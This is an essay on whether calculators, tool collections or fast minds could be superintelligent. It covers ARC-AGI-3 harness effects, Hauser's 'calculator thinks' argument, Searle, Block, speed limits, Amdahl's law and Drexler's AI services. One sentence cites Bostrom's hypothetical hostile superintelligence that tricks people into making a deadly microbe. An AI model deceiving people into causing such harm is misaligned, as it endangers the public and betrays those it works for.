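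Astra's score depends heavily on the harness. It scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at its maximum reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW also points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the two harnesses, a mistake it admits making in its own launch coverage.

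OpenAI had already found the same effect in Sol. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retain reasoning and condense long conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, has its own harness, and its developers say that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness and 30.16% without it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with the other results.

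ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. That is a good reason to use 62.7% when comparing Astra with Opus 5. But 99.9% is more informative about whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games when it has a working memory. A person who plays these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, and it would be odd to test her ability to learn by wiping her memory between moves.

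Astra also needed little experience of the games to learn them. ARC Prize found that, in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. It now reports that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked it out.

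But this does not make Astra a more efficient learner than a person by Chollet's definition. The test counts the actions a model takes inside a game but leaves out its training, which involved far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. That experience belongs in the denominator of Chollet's fraction. A company can also train its models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully designed tests with fixed questions can lose their value when models are trained on similar material. This is one reason ARC Prize switched to interactive games, though these may have the same problem.

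ARC Prize explicitly does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Real work is rarely like that. Someone who has to repair a failing school, for example, must first decide what would count as success, and other people will react to whatever she does. So a model can learn very well in one kind of setting without having shown that it can do so in others. A score of 99.9% therefore doesn't prove that a model is AGI, let alone superintelligent.

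### Hauser's argument that a calculator thinks

The objection that calculators do not understand anything has a longer history. Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, named his calculator Cal and offered a short argument:

1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first premise seems true because adding up a bill in one's head is an obvious example of thinking. "Thinking" also covers many mental activities, including judging, doubting and inferring, and a person can be thinking without doing all of them at once. The second premise seems true because people ordinarily say that calculators add and multiply.

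In most of the paper, Hauser defends these premises against people who say that Cal lacks something essential to real calculation. He applies each proposed requirement to humans as well. When somebody objects that Cal isn't conscious, he replies that none of us can observe anyone else's consciousness either, so if we really used consciousness to decide who thinks, we should doubt that other people do. He gives much the same reply to the complaint that computers have no will of their own and do only what we tell them.

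His answer about consciousness is weaker than it seems. We cannot observe other people's experiences directly, but they have brains like ours, behave as we do, and in many cases describe what they feel. None of this is true of a calculator. We can therefore be confident that other people are conscious and doubt that Cal is, without a double standard.

A harder objection is that Cal's symbols are not about anything. The digits 782 in the display stand for seats only because a person reads them that way. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that symbols get their meaning from causal connections with the things they stand for, as the word "dog" does for someone who has seen and heard dogs. Hauser answers that Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, used words for colours and sounds meaningfully. Besides, nobody can see or hear a number. If a system's numerals only need some connection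 to things it can count, he thinks Cal's ability to count key presses and repetitions of a step is enough.

The computer scientist William Rapaport commented on the argument at a philosophy conference in 1991, and *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) contains the exchange. Rapaport denies that a pocket calculator can count key presses or repetitions. The Texas Instruments chip of the 1970s suggests otherwise. It identifies a key by counting signal lines, and it multiplies by 3 by adding exactly three times, which requires some way of keeping count. But Rapaport's larger point still holds, because the chip cannot connect one count with another or apply counting to a new problem. He adds that Cal, the calculator in the argument, does not know what addition is, cannot set its own problems and cannot interpret its own answers.

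To solve this, Rapaport distinguishes two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability. He accepts that Cal thinks in this sense but finds the conclusion unexciting. In the maximal sense, a thing thinks only if it has all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass for a person in conversation, and Cal plainly doesn't think in that sense.

Hauser replies that these are differences in amount, not meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. Rapaport's maximal standard would also exclude Hauser's cat, who can't hold a conversation but surely wants to go out and knows where her food bowl is. Hauser seems to be right about the word, but he concedes that Cal has only a tiny amount of what people have a great deal of, which is enough to show that Cal isn't superintelligent.

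### Is it really the calculator that calculates?

One could reject Hauser's second premise by saying that the user does the calculating and the machine is just a tool. We would probably say this of an abacus, since the user has to move each bead and know when to carry. Rapaport rejects this objection because he thinks that anything that carries out a procedure for calculating is calculating.

An electronic calculator supports his view. When somebody enters 23 × 34 and presses =, the chip does the five additions and the carrying by itself. A user who has never learned to multiply will still get 782. Rapaport discusses a similar case, in which a person who adds by pressing buttons could truthfully say that he does not know how to add. The user supplies the question and uses the answer, but neither of these is multiplying.

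Critics of Hauser could also say that a calculator doesn't really follow rules. A falling stone obeys the law of gravity, but it isn't trying to get anything right and couldn't make a mistake. The transistors in a chip likewise do what physics makes them do. But a child who learns to carry digits can forget to, notice the error and correct it.

The Sinclair calculator's wrong answers make this objection quite persuasive. When it displays 0 instead of 1.57, its chip has run its program correctly. The answer is wrong only by the standards of trigonometry, which belong to the people using the machine.

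Hauser answers this too, saying it is enough that a person could carry out the calculator's procedure by hand and would be calculating while doing so. We can test this by imagining someone with a printout of the Texas Instruments program and some paper. She follows all the instructions and writes down 0111 1000 0010, the chip's code for 782. She may not know that she has multiplied anything. It seems natural to say that a multiplication took place, but not that she was thinking about multiplication, since she was thinking about the instructions.

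So Hauser's first premise is less secure than it looks. In everyday life, people who calculate are also thinking about what they are doing, so it is easy to treat calculating and thinking as the same. With Cal, we have to distinguish them. If calculating just means carrying out the steps, Cal calculates, but it is no longer obvious that calculating is thinking. If it means working with some grasp of what the steps are for, it may well be thinking, but Cal probably doesn't calculate.

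### The Chinese room and the giant table

The printout example closely resembles the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to write in response, and the rulebook is so good that his answers could have come from a native speaker. Searle argues that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running the rulebook as a program wouldn't either.

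According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle wanted to refute what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His main premise is that syntax, the rules for handling symbols, is not enough to give the symbols meaning. A common reply is that the man in the room is only part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, dismisses the argument as "logically and scientifically a dud" when Searle's supporters use it to show that computers can't think.

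Whoever is right, the Chinese room is an odd argument to cite against calculators. Searle assumes that the room performs as well as a person and asks whether anything in it understands. A calculator performs as well as a person only at arithmetic, so we can conclude that it isn't superintelligent without asking whether it understands.

In 1981 Ned Block, another philosopher, imagined a machine that holds a conversation without even a rulebook, by looking up every reply in a giant table. Programmers have listed all the sensible conversations of a certain length in advance. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own and displayed only that of its programmers.

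Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. Even for a conversation of only 40 remarks, with 100 sensible choices for each, the table would need 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, entries, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block was arguing about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

A calculator is not a small version of Block's machine, because it works out its answers instead of looking them up. A table of products for every pair of four-digit numbers would have 81 million entries, far more than the Texas Instruments chip could store. Rapaport examines the same distinction with a series of ever simpler "calculators". One can only add 2 and 3, the next is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and the last is a book of mathematical tables. He is unsure where thinking stops, but he suspects that the line falls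 between devices that carry out a program and objects that merely have the answers written on them. On that view, Cal is just on the thinking side, and Block's machine is hard to place because it runs a program that only looks things up.

Block's machine is a problem for anyone who judges intelligence by performance alone. Chollet would say it has enormous priors and no ability to learn, so its intelligence is close to zero. Bostrom's definition leaves open how an intellect works, so a lookup table that greatly outperformed people in virtually every domain might have to count as superintelligent, which many people would find absurd.

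But Block's programmers could enter only replies they could think of themselves. Somebody would have to discover new proofs and cures before adding them to the table, and whoever did that would be the superintelligence. The difficulty also arises only for a machine with superhuman breadth, which a calculator lacks whether it works out its answers or looks them up.

### If Hauser is right

One of the objections Hauser found hardest to answer is that a system with only one ability that looks like thinking isn't thinking at all, because thought requires many connected abilities. He replies with the example of a laptop called Sparky that runs the same arithmetic program as Cal, his calculator. He argues that it would be strange to say Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also run other software. He also complains that nobody has explained how many other abilities a thing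 needs before it can calculate, or why it needs them.

This is a good reply about thinking, but it doesn't carry over to superintelligence. As Dretske says, a person who can't do calculus can still love somebody, and in the same way a machine that can't write letters can still add. Whether Cal adds depends only on what it does when it adds, but whether it is superintelligent depends on everything else it can do. Sparky's extra programs make no difference to whether it adds, but they would count towards superintelligence if they were good enough and there were enough of them.

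Even if Hauser is right that Cal thinks, that would not make Cal superintelligent. Almost everyone agrees that Hauser's cat and all human beings think, and none of them is superintelligent. If Cal also had everything Rapaport says it lacks, it would understand what numbers are, set its own problems and interpret its own answers. It would be a remarkable machine, and might deserve to be called a mathematician of a very limited kind, but it still could not read a contract, comfort a child or find its way to the station.

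If Searle is right instead, no computer understands anything merely by running a program. A future machine could still outperform people at nearly everything, and it would then be superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, which leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. People who disagree about what thinking is can therefore still agree that a calculator isn't superintelligent.

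## What does greater speed add to a mind or a machine?

Greater speed lets a mind or a machine do more of what it can already do. A faster calculator does more arithmetic, while a faster machine that already thought as well as a person could do centuries of research in a day. The value of speed therefore depends on what the system can already do and on how much of its work is waiting for something else.

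### The fastest supercomputer and the brain

The TOP500 list ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that a Chinese machine called LineShine held first place in November 2026, with 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second. According to TOP500 (2026), that is about 80% of the hardware's theoretical maximum. LineShine earned its rank on Linpack, a test in which the machine solves an enormous set of simultaneous equations and so is in effect a very large calculator.

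Nobody knows exactly how much computing is needed to match a human brain. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. They come from counting brain cells and their connections, scaling up simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles sound. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and found a wider range plausible, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that these are rough calculations and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

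LineShine is at least 220 times as fast as Hutter's figures and 22 times as fast as the top of Carlsmith's range. The only figure it doesn't reach is 10²¹, which is about 450 times its speed.

LineShine probably isn't the most powerful computer in the world, because technology companies do not enter their largest AI systems in the TOP500 list. The Express Tribune (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who thinks LineShine would miss the top five if those systems were included. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites a count by the research company Epoch AI that the two biggest AI data centres together have as much computing power as 2.12 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI programs use, so the two sites together do about 2 × 10²¹. This figure is not directly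 comparable with LineShine's, because TOP500 counts high-precision operations, which are slower. But it exceeds even the amount that Carlsmith thinks a brain is unlikely to need.

Speed alone does not produce intelligence, or people would have noticed years ago. Carlsmith mentions Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that could already do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2020, forty times the top of Hutter's range. Fugaku only ran the programs its users gave it.

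Carlsmith's estimates assume that someone has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Engineers produce modern AI software by training it, which takes far more computing than running the finished program. One image-recognition program he cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. LineShine could in principle do the training operations in five seconds, but someone would first have to design the program and collect the labelled pictures.

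A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who built a brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Hardware still matters. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of an essay from 1993, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before there was hardware as powerful as a brain. He allowed for the far-fetched possibility of using weaker hardware and accepting a slower mind. The Texas Instruments calculator chip from the 1970s ran 4,000 instructions a second. If one second of human thought takes 10¹⁵ operations, the chip would need about 8,000 years for it, even with the right software and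 unlimited memory. Nobody could hold a conversation with a mind that slow, so greater speed can make a useless intelligence useful.

### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed would ever lead to human insight. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh used the idea to argue against those who expect faster chips to bring superintelligence. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2008 remark that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems," and wrote that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

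Walsh accepted that faster computers help AI researchers, and he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. But he thought that intelligence, at least in humans, also depends on many years of experience and training, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them.

Yampolskiy (2017) gives several replies in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Most intelligence tests have a time limit, so a faster thinker would score higher. Nobody has trained a dog for thousands of years, and animals have learned some sign language and basic arithmetic. Some people who are missing much of their brain have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain tissue is more adaptable than one might suppose. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, but would be able to if it ran fast enough.

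The reply about timed tests applies only to someone who could answer the questions with more time. A person who runs out of time would gain from thinking faster, but a dog could have a year for each question and still not understand it. The processor example has a similar weakness. A 286 with a good speech-recognition program could transcribe a recording slowly, so it would need only more speed to transcribe live speech. Without the program, it would fail at any speed. Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about whether a dog's brain has the equivalent of that program.

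Yampolskiy's point about training is stronger, because nobody has tried it. But his dog has a human teacher who understands chess, whereas Vinge's dog has only its own fast thoughts. If Yampolskiy's dog learned chess after a thousand years of lessons, the teacher would deserve much of the credit. Yampolskiy admits that this is all speculation until somebody can run the experiment on an accurate digital dog. He also agrees with Walsh that a system needs new algorithms, not just better hardware, to become better at improving itself.

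In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter suggested that an AI might surpass people through better mental representations, meaning better ways of describing a problem to itself. They also thought that brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer, would weaken Walsh's dog argument. Both replies seem right, but neither shows that speed would make a dog intelligent. Better representations improve the quality of thinking. An emulated human brain would already be able to learn chess, physics and programming, and Walsh's argument does not rule out that it would achieve a great deal if it ran faster.

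### A human mind at a million times the speed

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as an intellect that can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's description, from his 2014 book, of a brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

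The arithmetic is roughly right. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind that ran a million times faster would live through a year in about 32 seconds, and through about 900 years in eight hours.

The outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind. Bostrom says that someone thinking 10,000 times faster than normal could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is a slight overestimate for a one-metre fall, which takes about 0.45 seconds and would seem to last an hour and a quarter. At a million times normal speed, it would seem to last more than five days.

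Nobody has yet emulated a human brain at any speed. In a contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom noted that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. But a computer running a mind has to do the work of all its neurons. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to run a brain at its normal speed, running it a million times faster takes 10²¹ operations a second, or about as many as 450 LineShines can perform. Engineers would also have to divide the work among those machines without long communication delays.

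A mind like this might meet even the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. Twenty thousand experts would put in 200,000 years of work between them, and a mind running a million times faster would do that many years of work in 73 days. But all that work would be one person's thinking, and some problems may be beyond that person however long she works on them.

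In *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether speed alone could turn a human brain into a superintelligence, and whether it could do the same for a dog's brain. In reply, Hara Ra (1997) quoted another participant, Hal Finney, who had argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard she thought.

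Finney may be right, but it is difficult to know because nobody has had 900 years to study physics. An average person with that much time could learn far more mathematics than Einstein ever did. But many people spend years on a subject without having an original idea about it. If the cause is a limit on how they think, and not just a lack of time, a faster version of them would reach the same limit sooner.

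Bostrom also observes in his message that anyone of normal intelligence can carry out a computer program by hand, given enough scrap paper. This helps explain why speed might do more for a person than for a dog, which cannot follow written instructions at all. A fast enough person could in principle run the program of a much cleverer mind and read off its answers. Somebody would have to write that program first, and the person running it might not understand it, like the woman who follows the printout of a calculator's instructions.

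*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his distinction between speed and quality superintelligence. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, whether or not it is fast. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the other. A fast human-level mind might spend what it experiences as centuries learning to design a better mind, though a dog's mind sped up in the same way would presumably never try.

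### Chess and the price of looking further ahead

Even when a machine has a suitable program, greater speed may help less than one expects. The simplest chess program examines every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on, as far ahead as time allows. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one half-move (one side's turn) ahead means examining about 35 positions. Each further half-move multiplies that number by about 35, giving 1,225 positions at two half-moves and about 1.5 million at four.

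Each extra half-move therefore takes 35 times as much work. To find out how many more a computer can examine after a millionfold speed-up, we need to know how many times 35 must be multiplied by itself to make a million:

$$\frac{\log 1{,}000{,}000}{\log 35} \approx 3.9$$

So the faster computer sees only about four half-moves further, or two turns for each player.

A better method saves most of this work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then discovers that the opponent could answer a second move by winning a queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because one disastrous reply is enough. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. In the best case, where the program always examines the best moves first, each extra half-move multiplies the work by only about 5.9, the square root of 35, so a millionfold speed-up lets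 the program search about eight half-moves further instead of four.

The following table shows how far ahead a computer can look if its original speed lets it examine 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion, before each move.

| Method | Original speed | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Examining everything | 6 half-moves | about 10 half-moves |
| Ideal pruning | about 12 half-moves | about 20 half-moves |

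The slow computer with pruning searches more moves ahead than the fast computer without it. Real programs cannot always try the best move first, so pruning helps them less, but it costs almost nothing compared with a computer that is a million times faster.

AlphaZero, a more recent example, beat Stockfish in 2017 while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. Its training had made it good at picking out the moves worth considering, although it also did far more calculation on each position.

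Hutter points out that chess has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line to the end of the game, but that no computer could do this in practice. Even a child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a player who already does cannot play any better by thinking faster. Similarly, if a calculator correctly gives 782 for 23 × 34, a faster chip can only show the same number sooner.

### When thinking has to wait

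A fast mind may also have to wait for its slower surroundings. Hutter considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets less new information for each hour of thought. He suspects that anyone can do only so much with limited information. If the mind lived in a simulated world that sped up equally, the world's inhabitants would notice no change, which is one reason he distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion.

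Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If waiting takes up a share $w$ of a project and the rest becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{w + \frac{1-w}{s}}$$

Suppose researchers spend eight weeks of a ten-week project thinking and two weeks waiting for experiments. If they think ten times as fast, the thinking takes 0.8 weeks and the project takes 2.8, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. If they think a million times as fast, the thinking takes about five seconds, but the project still takes two weeks. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make the project more than five times as fast.

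The limit varies greatly with the kind of work. If a mathematician spends only 1% of her time waiting, faster thinking could speed up her work by a factor of up to 100. If waiting for patients' results takes up 80% of a medical study, faster thinking could speed it up by a factor of 1.25 at most. The same law explains why a faster chip would barely help someone using a pocket calculator, who spends nearly all the time pressing keys.

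*Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the same reading group, mentions that the writer Kevin Kelly objects to the idea that faster thought would transform the world, because he expects progress to soon depend on slower processes.

Kelly is right that such processes impose a limit, but under Amdahl's law that limit is fixed only if the waiting time stays the same. A researcher with centuries to think could plan her experiments more carefully. She might find that half of them were unnecessary, or that old data already contained the answer. If she cut the two weeks of waiting to one, the project would run at ten times its original speed. She could also run several experiments at once. But some waits are unavoidable. A study of whether a drug helps people live five years longer has to follow them for at least five years.

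### Letting a model think for longer

Developers of general AI models often use extra computing power to let a model work longer on its answer. Extra time would not improve a calculator's answer, which is the same however often it runs its program. Hutter describes anytime algorithms, which are programs that give better answers the longer they run. On realistic problems, though, many of them stop improving before they reach the best possible answer.

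Genewein and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can use the extra computing power. It can reason through more steps one after another, or do more work in parallel, for example by attempting the same problem many times. They consider this a major advantage over biological minds, even if each increase in computing helps less than the one before.

OpenAI tested both ways on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. An earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems, while o1, which had learned to reason at length before answering, solved 74% with one attempt at each. That gain came from new training as well as longer reasoning. When o1 used 64 times as much computing, by attempting every problem 64 times and giving its most common answer, its score rose nine percentage points to 83%.

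Voting over repeated attempts helps when a model's most likely answer to a problem is correct, but further votes change almost nothing once there have been enough attempts to identify that answer for every problem. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and it makes the same mistake whenever it fails. The majority of three attempts is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time, so another thousand attempts could add at most two percentage points. If the model has only a 40% chance of being right on each attempt, voting lowers its accuracy, and the majority of 101 attempts is right only about 2% of the time.

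A better way of choosing among the answers can raise this limit. OpenAI also had o1 attempt each problem 1,000 times and used a separately trained scoring program to pick the best answer, and the result rose to 93%. The program could sometimes select a correct answer that o1 had reached only a few times. As in chess, the improvement came partly from more computing and partly from a better method of using it.

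Memory can matter more than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with a good memory and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes to carry forward. With the good memory, its score was 3.3 percentage points short of perfect, so more reasoning could add no more than that.

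## Could many narrow tools together amount to superintelligence?

A collection of narrow tools would not be superintelligent unless something coordinated them, and the coordinator would have to be fairly general. The case for calling the collection superintelligent starts with existing tools. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, Stockfish beats everyone at chess, and AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any biologist could. If engineers kept adding tools until they had a superhuman one for every task, the collection would beat people at everything, even though no single tool would.

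### What a pile of tools leaves undone

Suppose doctors want to know why the children in a village keep falling ill. Somebody has to split this into smaller questions, such as whether the well is polluted and whether the sick children eat the same food. They also have to pick a tool for each question, notice when a laboratory result can't be right, and build a new tool if none exists. A calculator, a chess program and a protein predictor stored on the same computer do none of this.

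If "every task" includes this coordinating work, one of the tools can break down unfamiliar problems of any kind and is therefore not narrow. Otherwise, the collection fails to beat people at something important.

The coordinator matters even if the tools never make mistakes. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, each with a different tool, and the coordinator picks the right tool and gives it the right input 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 steps go right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the coordinator also catches and corrects four out of five of its mistakes, its error rate falls to 1% per step, and the chance of success rises to 82%.

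### A person with software

The obvious coordinator is a human. Sotos treats a person and a savant program (his term for a narrow superhuman system) as one system. In his diagram of 20 imaginary domains, the combination does at least as well as a human in every domain and better in the two that the program covers. If the person also had programs for the other 18, the diagram would show superhuman performance in all 20.

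The diagram leaves out the work between the domains, which the person still does at human speed and with human knowledge. If it never occurs to her that a protein's shape might explain the illness in the village, AlphaFold is no help. Amdahl's law also implies that even instant tools can save no more than the time their part of the work would otherwise take.

For a single purpose, though, a person with the right tool may be as effective as a superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a hostile superintelligence that designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos thinks a more urgent worry is malicious people who design the microbe with specialised software and make it themselves. Such people would be extremely dangerous, but they wouldn't be superintelligent, because the software would help them with only one kind of problem.

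Sotos also argues that highly capable biotechnology software must come before any superintelligence, because a superintelligence must excel in all domains and would need that software as a component. This doesn't quite follow, because Bostrom's definition requires excellence only in "virtually all" domains, and biotechnology could be an exception. A general system might also become excellent at biotechnology and many other subjects at about the same time, without anyone building a separate program for each.

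### One call to a calculator

A general AI model can take over much of the coordinating. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted that neural networks would use conventional software much as people do, for jobs such as symbolic mathematics and simulating physical systems. Developers now routinely give models such tools. Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI to split up complex problems and pass the parts that need superhuman precision to tools such as a code interpreter, which runs code.

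Suppose somebody asks a model whether 800 guests will fit in a hall with 23 rows of 34 seats. A typical call to a calculator goes like this:

1. The developer has written a list of the available tools. The entry for the calculator gives its name, what it does and what input it needs.
2. The model receives the list and the user's question together, as text.
3. Instead of an answer, the model produces a short request in a fixed format. The request names the calculator and gives the input 23 × 34.
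4. The harness, the software around the model, recognises the format and passes the input to the calculator.
5. The calculator returns 782, and the harness adds this number to the conversation.
6. The model continues from the longer text and replies that the hall is 18 seats short.

The calculator contributed only the product, 782. The model turned a question about guests into a multiplication, picked out the right numbers and worked out what the result meant for the party. The harness only passed messages between them. A different calculator would have given the same result. If the model had written 32 instead of 23, though, the calculator would have correctly returned 1,088, and the model would have reported that everyone would fit.

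A model that can write and run code can also make a missing tool. Suppose the host wants to keep 40 pairs of feuding relatives at least three rows apart, and nobody has a program for that. The model can write one, run it, use the error message to fix a mistake, and check the finished plan against the list of feuds. It would then have done all the work that a collection of tools leaves to its user. But the model's breadth comes from its training, and it was already general before anyone connected it to a calculator or an interpreter. The tools make it faster and more accurate, and they let it attempt larger problems.

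### A map of tasks with no gaps

Drexler thinks a network of AI services could handle coordination with no single AI in charge. He uses "service" to mean anything an AI system does for a user or another system, such as translating a letter or recognising a face. The complete network, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", would include services for interpreting people's requests, coordinating other services and developing new ones.

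He suggests picturing a map on which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the map, and a broader service is a bigger tile. A gap between tiles is a task that no service can yet do. To find the right tile for a request, the network could describe tasks and services as lists of numbers, called vectors, and choose the service whose vector is most similar to that of the task. A common measure is cosine similarity:

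$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Here $a \cdot b$ means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The length $|a|$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in $a$. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In a toy version with two numbers, the first measures how much a task involves pictures and the second how much it involves language. An image-labeling program is (1, 0) and a translation program is (0, 1). A request to translate a letter containing a small drawing might be (1, 3). Its similarity is 3/√10, or about 0.95, to the translation program and 1/√10, or about 0.32, to the image program, so the network chooses the translation program.

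Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, which a system learns from data. Drexler cites a search method that could find about 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. Alibaba used it to recommend products on a scale of billions of items and customers. So a network could quickly search even a very large collection of tools.

But finding the nearest tool doesn't split a problem into parts. A photograph of a foreign menu might be represented as (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.71 to both programs, and neither can do the job alone. Something has to work out that the network must extract the words from the picture before it can translate them. Drexler proposes adding further layers of services. When no existing service can handle a request, a slower one that uses more resources trains a new system to do it. A still broader service does AI research, searching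 for new designs, training methods and data. These high-level services would also delegate most of their work to narrower ones.

A network with all these layers would no longer be a collection of narrow tools, and Drexler doesn't claim otherwise. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". He regards "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in AGI. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI could do something that comprehensive services could not either misunderstands the term or doubts that such services are possible. This equivalence is true by definition, so it leaves open whether engineers can build a service that develops any other service without building something very like an AGI.

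Developers have so far built broader single systems than Drexler's account suggested. The blogger Scott Alexander, explaining Drexler's view in *Book Review* (2019), wrote that Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate AIs and that there was no reason to write one AI that did both jobs. Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all of human knowledge. By 2026 a single general model could translate, write software and prove theorems, because training one model on a huge range of material worked very well. Drexler was right that such models would also rely on specialised software, and today's systems are somewhere between the network of narrow tools he described and the single AI he doubted.

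The number of systems also depends on where one draws the boundary. Drexler describes a 2017 translation network that was one program from the outside but contained thousands of small components called experts. A manager component selected several experts for each fragment of a sentence. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, without anybody assigning those specialties.

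### Many agents instead of many tools

Genewein and colleagues consider a different kind of collection, one made up of AGIs. These might form automated companies or trade in markets, and pass each part of a problem to the member best suited to it. Groups of people already gain from working together. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a large accounting firm, which can do more work than one accountant. AGIs might organise themselves better than people do, since an AGI running a company could in effect talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of managers.

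This possibility suggests that a superintelligence could be a group, but it does not support the case for narrow tools, because every member already has roughly the breadth of a person. Genewein and colleagues also say that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of a program running at the same time.

Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a group of smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any existing group or machine across many general domains, so today's companies and governments do not qualify. According to *Superintelligence 5*, collectives are especially good at jobs whose parts members can do at the same time, but they lose time communicating. In its example, a person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people would find it only a little sooner than one would. A group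 can still do better than a fast individual when its members have different knowledge and approaches.

Current groups of AI agents have little of this variety. Genewein and colleagues say the agents' specialisation is often superficial, because it may only involve giving the same general model different instructions. If a developer tells one copy to write a program and another to criticise it, the critic is likely to miss the same mistakes as the programmer. Most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much more a group of near-identical models can achieve than its members would separately.

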